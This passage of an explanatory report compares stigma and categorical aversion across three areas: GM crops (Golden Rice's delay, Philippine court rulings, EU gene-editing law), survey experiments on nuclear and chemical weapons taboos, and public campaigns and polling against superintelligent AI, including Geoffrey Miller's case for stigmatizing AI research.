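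Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates a much smaller global saving in pesticide, 867 million kilograms or 6.5% of the total used on these crops. The two estimates are compatible because Klümper and Qaim averaged results across studies, many of which dealt with insecticide on Bt cotton, while Brookes added up the weight of pesticide, much of which is herbicide. Insect-resistant cotton accounts for 427 million kilograms, about half of the saving. Brookes also estimates that the environmental impact of the spraying fell by 15.3%, using an index that weights each chemical by its hazards. He works for a consultancy, and Bayer, which sells GM seed, has funded earlier editions of his research. His figures depend on a judgement about what farmers would have sprayed on conventional crops.

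### What the delay of Golden Rice cost

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice makes beta-carotene in its leaves but not in its grain, so in 1999 scientists inserted two genes to restart the process there. They intended to offer the seed to poor farmers at no extra charge. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Greenpeace and other groups opposed the rice, arguing that it was unnecessary and a way to win acceptance for other GM crops.

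Wesseler and Zilberman asked why India had not introduced a crop with such large benefits. Their model compares the value of introducing it at once with the value of waiting. N is the net benefit of introducing the rice, and G is an extra cost that the government fears, whether scientific or political. The government expects to learn at some point whether the fear is justified. The chance that it proves groundless is q, h is the yearly rate at which an answer arrives, and μ is the discount rate. Introducing the rice at once is worth N − G. Waiting is worth q × N × h ÷ (μ + h), because the government will then go ahead only if the fear was groundless, and the benefit will come later. Waiting is the better choice if

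G > N × [μ + (1 − q)h] ÷ (μ + h)

They used a pessimistic forecast of the health benefits, in which the rice removed about 9% of India's burden of vitamin A deficiency. They valued a healthy year of life at $500 and subtracted about $20 million in costs, mostly for publicity. This made N $2.76 billion. They set q at 0.5, h at 0.1 (an expected wait of ten years) and μ at just under 3%. The right-hand side is then 0.614 × $2.76 billion, or about $1.7 billion, equivalent to $199 million a year for ten years. They also calculated that India lost 1.4 million years of healthy life because the rice was postponed from 2002 to 2012.

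The model also implies that protest is most effective just before a decision. Each dollar of feared cost counts for $1.63 of known cost when an answer is ten years away, and $1.89 when it is two years away.

Campaigners for GM crops emphasized the life-years estimate. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* attributed the estimated loss to opposition to GM technology. But the model assumes that farmers could have had the rice in 2002, and its $1.7 billion figure is inferred from the fact that India did not approve it. If there was no finished variety to approve, that would explain the delay without opposition.

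Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that this was largely what had happened. The first version contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and a much richer one did not appear until 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers in each country wanted to grow, and in Philippine trials the new rice yielded less than its conventional parents. Protesters uprooted a trial plot there in 2013, but Stone and Glover thought this made little difference. Indian breeders added support for their argument in 2017, when they reported that the inserted DNA in the line they had been using had disrupted a gene needed for growth and stunted the plants.

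In *Golden Rice*, a reply to their critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) maintained that misguided regulations had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years. Regulation did make the technical problems harder to solve. Approval covers one particular insertion of the gene, so developers who had built their safety case around a poor insertion had to start again. Regulators also preferred plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that scientists use as markers, and removing those genes took time.

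In the Philippines, approval itself seems to have accounted for roughly 4.4 years of the delay. The developers applied for a field trial in February 2017 and received permission for commercial growing in July 2021, so some 15 of the 19 years after 2002 had passed before they applied. In Wesseler and Zilberman's model, India would lose about 680,000 life-years from a 4.4-year delay, instead of 1.4 million. Even the smaller figure overstates the loss due to stigma, because some safety testing would have been necessary anyway.

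Postponing Golden Rice by ten years postpones its benefits in all later years, and farmers would have adopted it gradually, so many of the 1.4 million life-years would have been lost after 2012. The model also assumes that vitamin A deficiency would continue indefinitely. In the Philippines it fell from about 40% of young children in 2003 to 15% in 2008, after years of handing out vitamin capsules and adding vitamins to food. The rate rose to 20% by 2013, so Golden Rice could still have helped, but less than a forecast from the 2003 rate would suggest.

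Jarvis and colleagues could test their model of German power stations on data they had held back, but no country has grown Golden Rice on a scale that would allow a similar test. Without a control group, a cost model can show how large a loss would be under its assumptions, which assumptions matter most, and whether a decision would still make sense under less favourable ones. Funding Golden Rice would have made sense even then, because publicity and breeding would have cost so little that even a small fraction of the forecast benefit would have repaid them. But the model cannot show how much of the delay opponents caused, because that depends on how soon breeders would have had a good variety without opposition.

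### The Philippine courts

Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared Golden Rice in 2018, and the Philippines cleared it for food in 2019. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially, according to PhilRice, the state institute that developed the local varieties. Farmers had harvested only small amounts when Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, took the government to court.

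In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit for growing genetically modified rice commercially and halted work on Bt eggplant. The rules required the biosafety committee for each field trial to include a local elected official, but the committee for Isabela province had none when PhilRice applied for the rice trial permit or when it received the permit. PhilRice added an official two months later, before the trial began. The judges held that this was too late and that the later commercial permit was therefore invalid. They added that courts must apply the precautionary principle when full scientific certainty is lacking.

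The judges had a point about the committee, since its purpose was to give local people a say. But a new review could have fixed the defect. Their order instead stopped both crops until the agencies submitted proof of safety, and no crop can be proven completely safe. The judges also did not compare the eggplant's risks with those of the insecticide that farmers use when they don't grow it, which some Philippine growers spray dozens of times a season.

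PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025 while the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Meanwhile, Philippine farmers were growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares, so the obstacles do not apply equally to every GM crop.

In April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. PhilRice and the non-profit International Rice Research Institute designed it to supply 30% to 50% of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant women need. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG wants the approval suspended. The group argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and warns that corporations will own farmers' seed. Poverty is the underlying cause,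 but children need iron now and ending poverty will take much longer. The warning about corporations also applies more to commercial GM maize than to a rice developed by two public-interest institutes.

The crops' supporters have also given opponents reasons for distrust. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event that the organisation, which promotes crop biotechnology, held in September and October 2026 for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. The industry group CropLife Philippines helped organise it, and Bayer had co-hosted a similar workshop a year earlier. Judges need to understand the science, but a later ruling for one side is less credible if they learned it from that side's allies.

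### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 a drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered maize that included GM grain. Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, called it poison and refused it. Several neighbouring countries accepted GM maize on the condition that it was milled first so that it couldn't be planted, but Zambia refused milled maize too.

Zambia's government cited possible dangers to people who eat maize at almost every meal, and the risk of losing exports to Europe if GM plants spread. The health argument was weak, because Americans had been eating the same maize for about six years and the alternative for some Zambians was hunger. The worry about exports was more reasonable, because farmers can be ruined if customers refuse their crop, even when it is harmless. Rich Europeans gave up little by rejecting GM food, but their preferences could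 influence a much poorer country.

Aid agencies found other grain, and the mass starvation that some had predicted did not happen. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who went hungry for longer while the agencies removed and replaced the maize.

### What breeders and farmers used instead

Since the 1920s, breeders have also changed plants' DNA by exposing seeds to radiation, and later to chemicals, to cause random mutations. They keep the few plants that turn out useful. An international database lists more than 3,000 varieties bred this way, including barley for whisky and a popular red grapefruit. EU law exempts them from the GM rules, and organic farmers may grow them.

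Regulating GM crops more strictly than varieties bred by random mutation is hard to justify if the concern is unpredictable changes to DNA. In 2008 a Portuguese team found that irradiating rice altered the activity of more genes than inserting a gene did. Nobody has shown that mutant varieties have harmed anyone, so their long record is a better reason to relax the rules on GM crops than to tighten those on mutants. The bigger loss from strict GM rules is probably in traits that random mutation can't produce, such as Bt insect resistance. Where governments keep Bt crops out, farmers facing the pests Bt controls usually spray more insecticide or accept a smaller harvest. Much European maize suffers little from those pests, so the loss there is smaller than in Philippine eggplant fields.

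Strict approval rules also favour large companies. In a 2011 industry survey, the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market was $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. A firm that earned an extra $10 per hectare for ten years would need 350,000 hectares to recover the regulatory cost alone. Maize and soybeans easily cover that area, but the Philippines grows eggplant on only about 20,000 hectares. Even the inventors of Golden Rice partnered with the agrochemical company Syngenta in 2000, partly because it knew how to apply for approval. Opponents who disliked corporate control of seed thus helped to make GM crops too expensive for most developers other than corporations. Patents and mergers would have concentrated the industry somewhat anyway.

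### Gene editing and the new European law

CRISPR can make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's DNA without leaving any foreign gene behind. The result may be identical to a natural mutation. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such new techniques were subject to the GM rules, because the exemption for mutation breeding covered only older methods with a long safety record. The court was interpreting a 2001 law that predated CRISPR, and it had some reason to be cautious about so new a method. But the ruling meant that breeders needed GM approval to sell a plant with a mutation made by CRISPR and could sell one with the same mutation freely if radiation had caused it, even though an inspector might not be able to tell the two plants apart by testing them.

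The European Parliament and the EU member states adopted a new regulation on gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes its two categories. Category 1 covers plants equivalent to conventional ones, and category 2 covers the rest, which remain under an adapted version of the GM rules. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants need the same approval as any other GM crop.

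Critics think the reform goes too far. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement accusing Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) explains that companies will be able to patent edited plants, though not traits that occur in nature, and that farmers will keep the right to save and replant seed. Organic farmers may not use the edited plants, even though they may grow varieties bred with radiation.

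The reform moves the rules closer to judging a plant by its traits. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or to produce insecticidal substances cannot enter category 1. Excluding herbicide-tolerant plants responds to a real problem with resistant weeds, but the ban on insecticidal plants is harder to defend because insect-resistant crops are the ones that have most clearly reduced spraying.

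## Survey experiments on stigma and risk judgement

Europe's new law on gene editing is based on the idea that two plants with the same traits deserve the same treatment, however breeders made them. Survey experiments can test whether ordinary people reason this way. Researchers describe different types of options with similar consequences and see whether people still reject one of them. Categorical aversion means rejecting an option because of its type, even when its expected effects are no worse than the alternatives'. It is hard to identify in historical records because gas, reactors and modified crops differ from their substitutes in many ways at once.

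### Separating a weapon from its effects

In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe each option by a set of features and choose the value of each feature at random. A respondent might compare a nuclear strike that would kill few people with a conventional strike that would kill many. Over thousands of such choices, the nuclear and conventional strikes have the same mix of other features, so a difference in average approval must come from the weapon or from what people assume about it.

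In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) used this method on 1,046 American adults in January 2023. In their scenario, Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the American military was considering an attack on a factory that built weapons for enemy warships. The strikes varied by the factory's nationality (Chinese or Russian), the type of weapon (six types), the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people), which made 72 possible strikes. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes. For each pair, they rated both strikes from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve) and then chose one, which produced 20,920 observations.

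The starting point for the estimates is a conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success and "some" deaths, which scores 2.84. Each change then raises or lowers the score:

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success | +0.18 |
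| "Many" deaths | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths | −0.57 |

The effect of cyber weapons is small enough to be chance, and it made no real difference whether the factory was Chinese or Russian.

A nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and "some" deaths scores 2.11 for approval (2.84 − 0.91 + 0.18). A conventional strike with a 65% chance of success and "a massive amount of" deaths scores 2.27 (2.84 − 0.57). People approved of the conventional strike slightly more, although it would kill more people and was much more likely to fail. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a conventional one with a 65% chance, they chose the conventional strike 76% of the time.

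Switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowers approval by more than going from the fewest deaths to the most. Allison and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deaths mattered most to respondents. Their estimates support this for ordinary weapons, where moving from cyber weapons to cluster munitions lowers approval by only 0.30. About 71% of respondents called the number of deaths very important to their decisions, compared with 58% for the type of weapon, but they may not have realised how much the word "nuclear" influenced them.

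Stigma also seems to make people less sensitive to the degree of harm. Raising the number of deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval of conventional strikes by 0.72 but of nuclear strikes by only 0.30. Part of this difference may come from the rating scale, because people who had already given a nuclear strike the lowest score could not rate it any lower.

The vague wording about deaths is a more serious problem. A respondent may have imagined "a massive amount" as thousands for a conventional bomb and hundreds of thousands for a nuclear one, so some of the apparent aversion to nuclear weapons may be an ordinary belief that they kill more people. Allison and colleagues avoided exact figures partly because nobody knows them before an attack and partly because large numbers can numb people.

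### Why surveys disagree about the nuclear taboo

Earlier experiments had found much more willingness to use nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about destroying an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was no more likely to succeed than a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. They concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons was weak and depended mostly on how militarily useful the weapons were. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino reported that most Americans would support killing two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

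NSC-68, an American policy document from 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war but that many people in allied countries would doubt it was just (Schwartz 2024). Schwartz's surveys in the United States and India suggest that the document overestimated foreign opposition. In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, he reports that people were no more likely to object when an ally used nuclear weapons than when their own government did, and that between 37% and 54% supported their use. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons.

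China and Russia could answer a nuclear strike with one of their own, which may explain part of the disagreement. Allison and colleagues consider retaliation a secondary concern. Their respondents thought a significant Chinese counterattack almost equally likely after a conventional strike (87.1%) and a chemical one (87.6%). They thought it most likely after a strike with cluster munitions, which they accepted fairly readily. But the researchers didn't ask how severe the counterattack would be, and someone who thinks China equally likely to answer a conventional or a nuclear strike can still fear the answer to the nuclear one much more.

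Allison and colleagues suggest that Americans tolerate nuclear weapons less when they can see other ways to achieve the same goal. Press, Sagan and Valentino gave people one conventional alternative, whereas the conjoint experiment presented five other kinds of weapon.

Adding alternatives can also make a nuclear strike more acceptable. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,957 Americans considered a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They chose between continuing the ground war, which would kill up to 40,000 Americans, and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians. Support for the strike rose with the number of American soldiers at risk, even among people who opposed nuclear weapons. When the researchers offered the ground war and both nuclear strikes together, some people who had found the smaller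 strike appalling came to support it because it seemed a lesser evil than the larger one.

The same experiments showed that people value lives unevenly. Support for a nuclear strike was higher when it would reduce American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it would reduce them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both save 8,000 soldiers. Support was also higher among people who favoured harsh punishment at home, such as the death penalty.

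### Gas or the bomb

Survey results also differ on which weapon people reject most. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), in *The lesser evil*, surveyed 2,350 American and British citizens, who judged nuclear weapons more destructive but were more averse to chemical weapons. Each person read about a war with North Korea and a proposed strike with one kind of weapon. Among those who passed simple attention checks, 43% approved of a conventional bombing campaign, 21% of a nuclear strike and 14% of a chemical strike.

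A follow-up survey of 596 people suggests why. Most thought chemical and nuclear weapons equally unethical and equally barbaric. But more than twice as many associated "rogue states" with chemical weapons as with nuclear weapons, and 60% associated modern, powerful countries more with nuclear weapons, compared with 6% for chemical weapons. This fits Price's account of gas as a weapon that marked its users as uncivilised, and the older idea that possessing nuclear weapons brings prestige.

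Allison and colleagues found the opposite order, with nuclear weapons below chemical ones. They did not mention rogue states, and they gave everyone a short description of each weapon, which may have reminded people how destructive a nuclear bomb is. In the North Korean scenario, the allies had already destroyed the enemy's nuclear and chemical arsenals, so respondents had less reason to fear retaliation. The North Korea survey also ran earlier, in the spring of 2021, while the conjoint experiment came after Russia had made nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine. In December 2022, 69% of Americans said they were anxious about a possible nuclear war.

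In the conjoint experiment, responses to chemical and nuclear strikes differed by only 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread), while both differed from responses to conventional strikes by more than 0.5. Small changes in a scenario could easily reverse the order of chemical and nuclear strikes, so their order matters less than the gap between them and conventional strikes.

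In the North Korean scenario, raising the estimate of civilian deaths from at least 25,000 to at least 100,000 had no significant effect on approval, but in the conjoint experiment the number of deaths had a large effect. This is probably because people judge quantities by comparison. Participants who read about a single strike had nothing to compare 100,000 deaths with, while those who rated 20 strikes could see that some would kill more people than others. When a president presents the public with one plan, the situation is more like reading about a single strike, so conjoint experiments may overstate how much deaths would affect opinion in a real war.

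### Support that people hide

These surveys all asked people directly, but some people may be ashamed to admit that they would use gas. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, call people who oppose gas only in public "insincere norm-holders". An ordinary survey cannot distinguish them from sincere opponents.

A list experiment can estimate how many there are without exposing anyone. The researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what a particular person thinks of the sensitive one. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with it:

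share who agree = average with the sensitive statement − average without it

If the averages were, hypothetically, 2.25 and 2.00, about 25% of people would agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10% admitted this when asked directly, another 15% would be hiding it.

About 10% of Americans openly supported using chemical weapons in war and about 15% more did so privately, according to a 2022 summary by Blair and colleagues for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. Across three list experiments, they put this hidden support between 10% and 17%.

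List experiments protect privacy but reduce precision, because the harmless statements add random variation. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others. Similar results from three experiments make the finding more credible than a single experiment would.

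Hidden support is evidence that the stigma works, since people would not hide an opinion that carried no disgrace. It also means the stigma has silenced more people than it has persuaded. Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades suggests that the stigma could weaken quickly if a popular leader made the private view respectable. Blair and colleagues worry that a shock like the attacks of 11 September 2001 could have the same effect.

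The estimated hidden support for gas also complicates the comparison between gas and nuclear weapons. In the North Korean scenario, approval of the two differed by only seven percentage points, which is less than that estimate. If people conceal support for gas more than support for nuclear strikes, some of their greater stated aversion to gas may reflect what they are willing to admit.

### Absolute opposition to modified food

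Many opponents of genetically modified food say that no evidence about its risks or benefits would change their minds. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports that 64% of Americans surveyed opposed genetic modification. Of those opponents, 71%, or 45% of the whole sample, agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, both in general and by the thought of eating modified food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions.

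Absolute opposition to genetically engineered food is more common in France and Germany than in the United States. Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people across the three countries for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*. Among opponents, 93.1% in France and 87.4% in Germany said that consequences made no difference to their view. According to slides from their 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, absolute opponents were about 53% of all American respondents, 73% of Germans and 85% of the French.

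Critics doubt that absolute opponents of genetically modified food are indifferent to harm. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and found that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in these opponents' moral judgements as disgust did. They called the opponents' position "empty absolutism" because it was an answer to a hypothetical question. Someone who believes that modified food is dangerous may be unable to imagine that it is safe when asked to in a survey.

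The ratio of 30 is less decisive than it sounds because it compares explained variation, which for a single factor is the square of its correlation. The correlation is only about 5.5 times as strong. The aversion could also cause the perception of harm. A person might reject modified food first and then, through the affect heuristic, come to believe that it is dangerous. The original team rejected the criticism, but other psychologists who measured disgust differently found that worry and suspicion were much more common reactions to modified food than disgust was.

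People who give absolute answers may still change their minds. In the 2019 talk, Inbar and colleagues reported that opposition responded to arguments that addressed people's moral objections. This is a problem for campaigns that only repeat safety findings, because many opponents say safety is not their main objection.

People's behaviour is also less absolute than their stated opposition to genetically modified food. British shoppers bought modified tomato purée when it first went on sale, and most Americans eat food with modified ingredients, though many may not know it.

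### Confidence and knowledge

Opponents may also be wrong about how much they know. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked more than 2,000 American and European adults how well they understood genetically modified food, then tested their knowledge of science (CU Boulder, *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds*, 2019). The test included five statements about genetics, such as "All plants and animals have DNA". The most extreme opponents rated their own understanding highest and scored lowest.

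Among more moderate people, those who thought they knew more generally did know more, but among extreme opponents, those who thought they knew more tended to know less. Fernbach and colleagues found similar results in representative samples from the United States, France and Germany, and for gene therapy, a medical use of the same technology. They did not find the pattern for climate change, so it is not a general feature of people with strong views about science.

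The scoring could have produced part of the result, because wrong answers lost more points when respondents were more confident in them, and extreme opponents may be more confident about everything. Fernbach and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, scoring answers only as right or wrong.

*Are GM food opponents stupid?* (Robinson 2019), a rebuttal published by the campaign group GMWatch, questions whether the study's evidence supports such an unflattering conclusion. The study's quiz on basic science doesn't test what people know about resistant weeds or seed patents, where opponents' case is strongest. The study also can't show whether ignorance leads to extreme opposition or whether people who are already certain stop learning. Either way, its results fit the idea that stigma makes people surer of their judgement of a risk without making it more accurate.

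### When a categorical refusal makes sense

Rejecting a whole type of weapon can be sensible even if a particular strike would kill few people. Press, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans who opposed nuclear strikes seemed to do so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that other countries would follow. Schelling made the same argument for a bright line. Respondents who reason this way are weighing consequences that the survey's description of the strike left out, so an analyst who counted only the deaths would wrongly call them irrational.

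Fear of setting a precedent also explains why support for a nuclear strike rises with the number of soldiers it would save. A larger gain is more likely to outweigh the expected harm of weakening the norm against nuclear use. People who reason this way don't treat nuclear use as unthinkable, but their answers are consistent.

Other results are harder to defend. Someone who has rejected a bomb that would kill 100,000 people has no good reason to accept it once the military also offers one that would kill two million, since the smaller bomb would do the same damage and set the same precedent either way. Schwartz found that people judged nuclear use by unfriendly countries more harshly than use by their own government or its allies. But a strike by the United States would set at least as strong a precedent as one by a weaker country, so loyalty must explain part of the difference.

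Concern about precedent cannot explain the greater aversion to gas in the North Korean scenario either. In the follow-up survey, more people picked nuclear use than chemical use as the more dangerous precedent. Their aversion to gas seems to have come partly from its association with disreputable users. That association is a poor reason to prefer a nuclear strike to a chemical one, though it may still help keep soldiers from using either weapon.

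The defence based on escalation hardly applies to food, since eating modified maize does not invite retaliation. Refusing all modified food could still be a reasonable rule for shoppers who distrust regulators and can't check each crop themselves, especially if other food costs little more. But absolute opponents want the technology prohibited, which would impose their rule on farmers who lose crops to insects and children who lack vitamin A, and can do them serious harm.

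### The distance from surveys to real decisions

In these experiments, approving or disapproving of a strike had no real consequences for respondents or anyone else. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios lack the political context in which people form opinions. Before the 2016 American election, they ran an experiment that used Donald Trump's real statements about nuclear weapons, so that party loyalty could influence the answers as it would in an actual dispute.

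A 1944 survey in Hawaii that asked American soldiers about gas comes closer to real stakes. Some of the soldiers had trained with tear gas in basic training, and *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* finds that this experience reduced support for chemical weapons. Feeling the effects of a mild gas seems to have strengthened their aversion, even though they were at war with an enemy that had used chemical weapons.

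Voters and soldiers don't decide whether to use these weapons. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found substantial differences between elite and public views. Public opinion can still matter indirectly. Allison and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing poll results changed British MPs' views on foreign policy, and other research in which public resistance made military officers more reluctant to recommend force.

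The largest gap in the evidence is that no experiment randomly exposed people to a real stigmatization campaign. Researchers randomly varied the weapons, odds of success and numbers of deaths in their scenarios. The experiments therefore measure existing aversions, but do not show whether campaigners, schoolbooks, films or the weapons' own effects created them.

The United States did not join the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. In a survey 15 years later, fewer than a third of Americans strongly supported a ban on them, while more than two-thirds strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The campaign against cluster munitions may have had more influence in countries that joined the treaty, but a survey of Americans alone cannot show this.

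Researchers have come closest to testing a campaign by showing people short messages. Schwartz notes that support for nuclear use falls when people read vivid accounts of the human suffering it causes or learn that deliberately targeting civilians violates international law. These effects appear minutes after people read the text. To learn whether a campaign creates a lasting stigma, researchers would have to expose randomly chosen towns or groups to it and compare their opinions with those of unexposed ones months or years later.

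## Campaigns against superintelligent AI and their measured effects

The evidence on the effects of the campaign against superintelligence comes from polls, company records and the timing of events, because nobody randomised the campaign. Public hostility has three targets: superintelligence (AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), the companies and people building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and the everyday use of chatbots and image generators. People can hold one of these attitudes without the others. For example, an accountant who uses ChatGPT every day may want to forbid superintelligence, and an illustrator who despises AI pictures may never have thought about superintelligence.

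The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, and ControlAI, a campaign group in London, focus on superintelligence. A British lawmaker who wants to ban it called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders attacks both superintelligence and the owners of AI companies. Shame about everyday use of AI has mostly spread informally, through insults such as "slop" for AI-generated pictures and text.

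### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a one-sentence statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as politically far apart as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, also signed, as did five Nobel laureates and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

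Beatrice Fihn, another signatory, led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, so she had experience of deliberate stigmatization. But the statement itself isn't written to disgrace anyone, and developers could in principle meet its conditions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The signatories had different targets. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore came closer to stigma when he called creating superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about products people already use, which he thought could "turn us all into slop junkies".

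### What the polls asked

FLI released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until there was agreement that it was safe and controllable. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who did not choose fast, unregulated development, whatever else they thought.

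Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports an earlier poll of 1,509 American adults, conducted in July and August 2025. Respondents were told that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause" on AI that could "outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place", and asked whether they supported or opposed the idea. About 67% supported it, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. The wording probably raised support, because it mentioned experts and regulations but not the possibility that China might carry on.

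A year later, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported similar support for a bill to ban superintelligence:

| Source | Date | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until there is agreement that it is safe | 64% |
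| Common Dreams | September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% |

The survey questions differ, so the table can't show a trend. It does show that about two-thirds of Americans supported some kind of pause before FLI published its statement, so the campaign may have drawn on existing support more than it created new support. The people who backed the bill were judging a description of it, since its sponsors did not publish the text until about two weeks after the poll came out.

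Americans seem to prefer slowing AI to stopping it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that same month that people wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. A ban aimed only at superintelligence could fit those views, but a general stigma on AI would not. In October, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

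The best long-run comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 50% in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. This increase followed both the release of ChatGPT and FLI's widely reported March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so their effects are hard to separate. But the rise came more than two years before the campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

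In a longer analysis, the Future of Life Institute found that most Americans also expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway. This could weaken the campaign, because a norm spreads partly through people expecting others to follow it. A company that thinks superintelligence is inevitable has little reason to leave it to a competitor.

### Geoffrey Miller's case for disgrace

In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that moral stigma could stop AI companies from building human-level AI. He predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would provoke a backlash, after which the public would consider AI research evil and AI researchers tainted. He expected many researchers to leave, because they are used to high status and have other well-paid careers open to them. Investors would avoid AI as some already avoid tobacco and gambling, and banks,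 law firms and chip suppliers would stop doing business with AI companies to protect their own reputations. Strict laws would then be easier to pass, and ordinary people would help enforce them by reporting violators.

Miller cited chemical weapons and human cloning as cases in which stigma had made bans "fairly easy". But governments took 68 years to get from the Geneva Protocol to a ban on possessing chemical weapons, and the UN never agreed on a binding treaty against cloning.

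Miller at first presented the backlash as a forecast and took no position on whether it would be good. He later told readers he would probably argue that it was a good strategy. He wanted enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone physically hurt researchers or executives. One reader who shared his aims doubted that anybody could adjust public anger so precisely.

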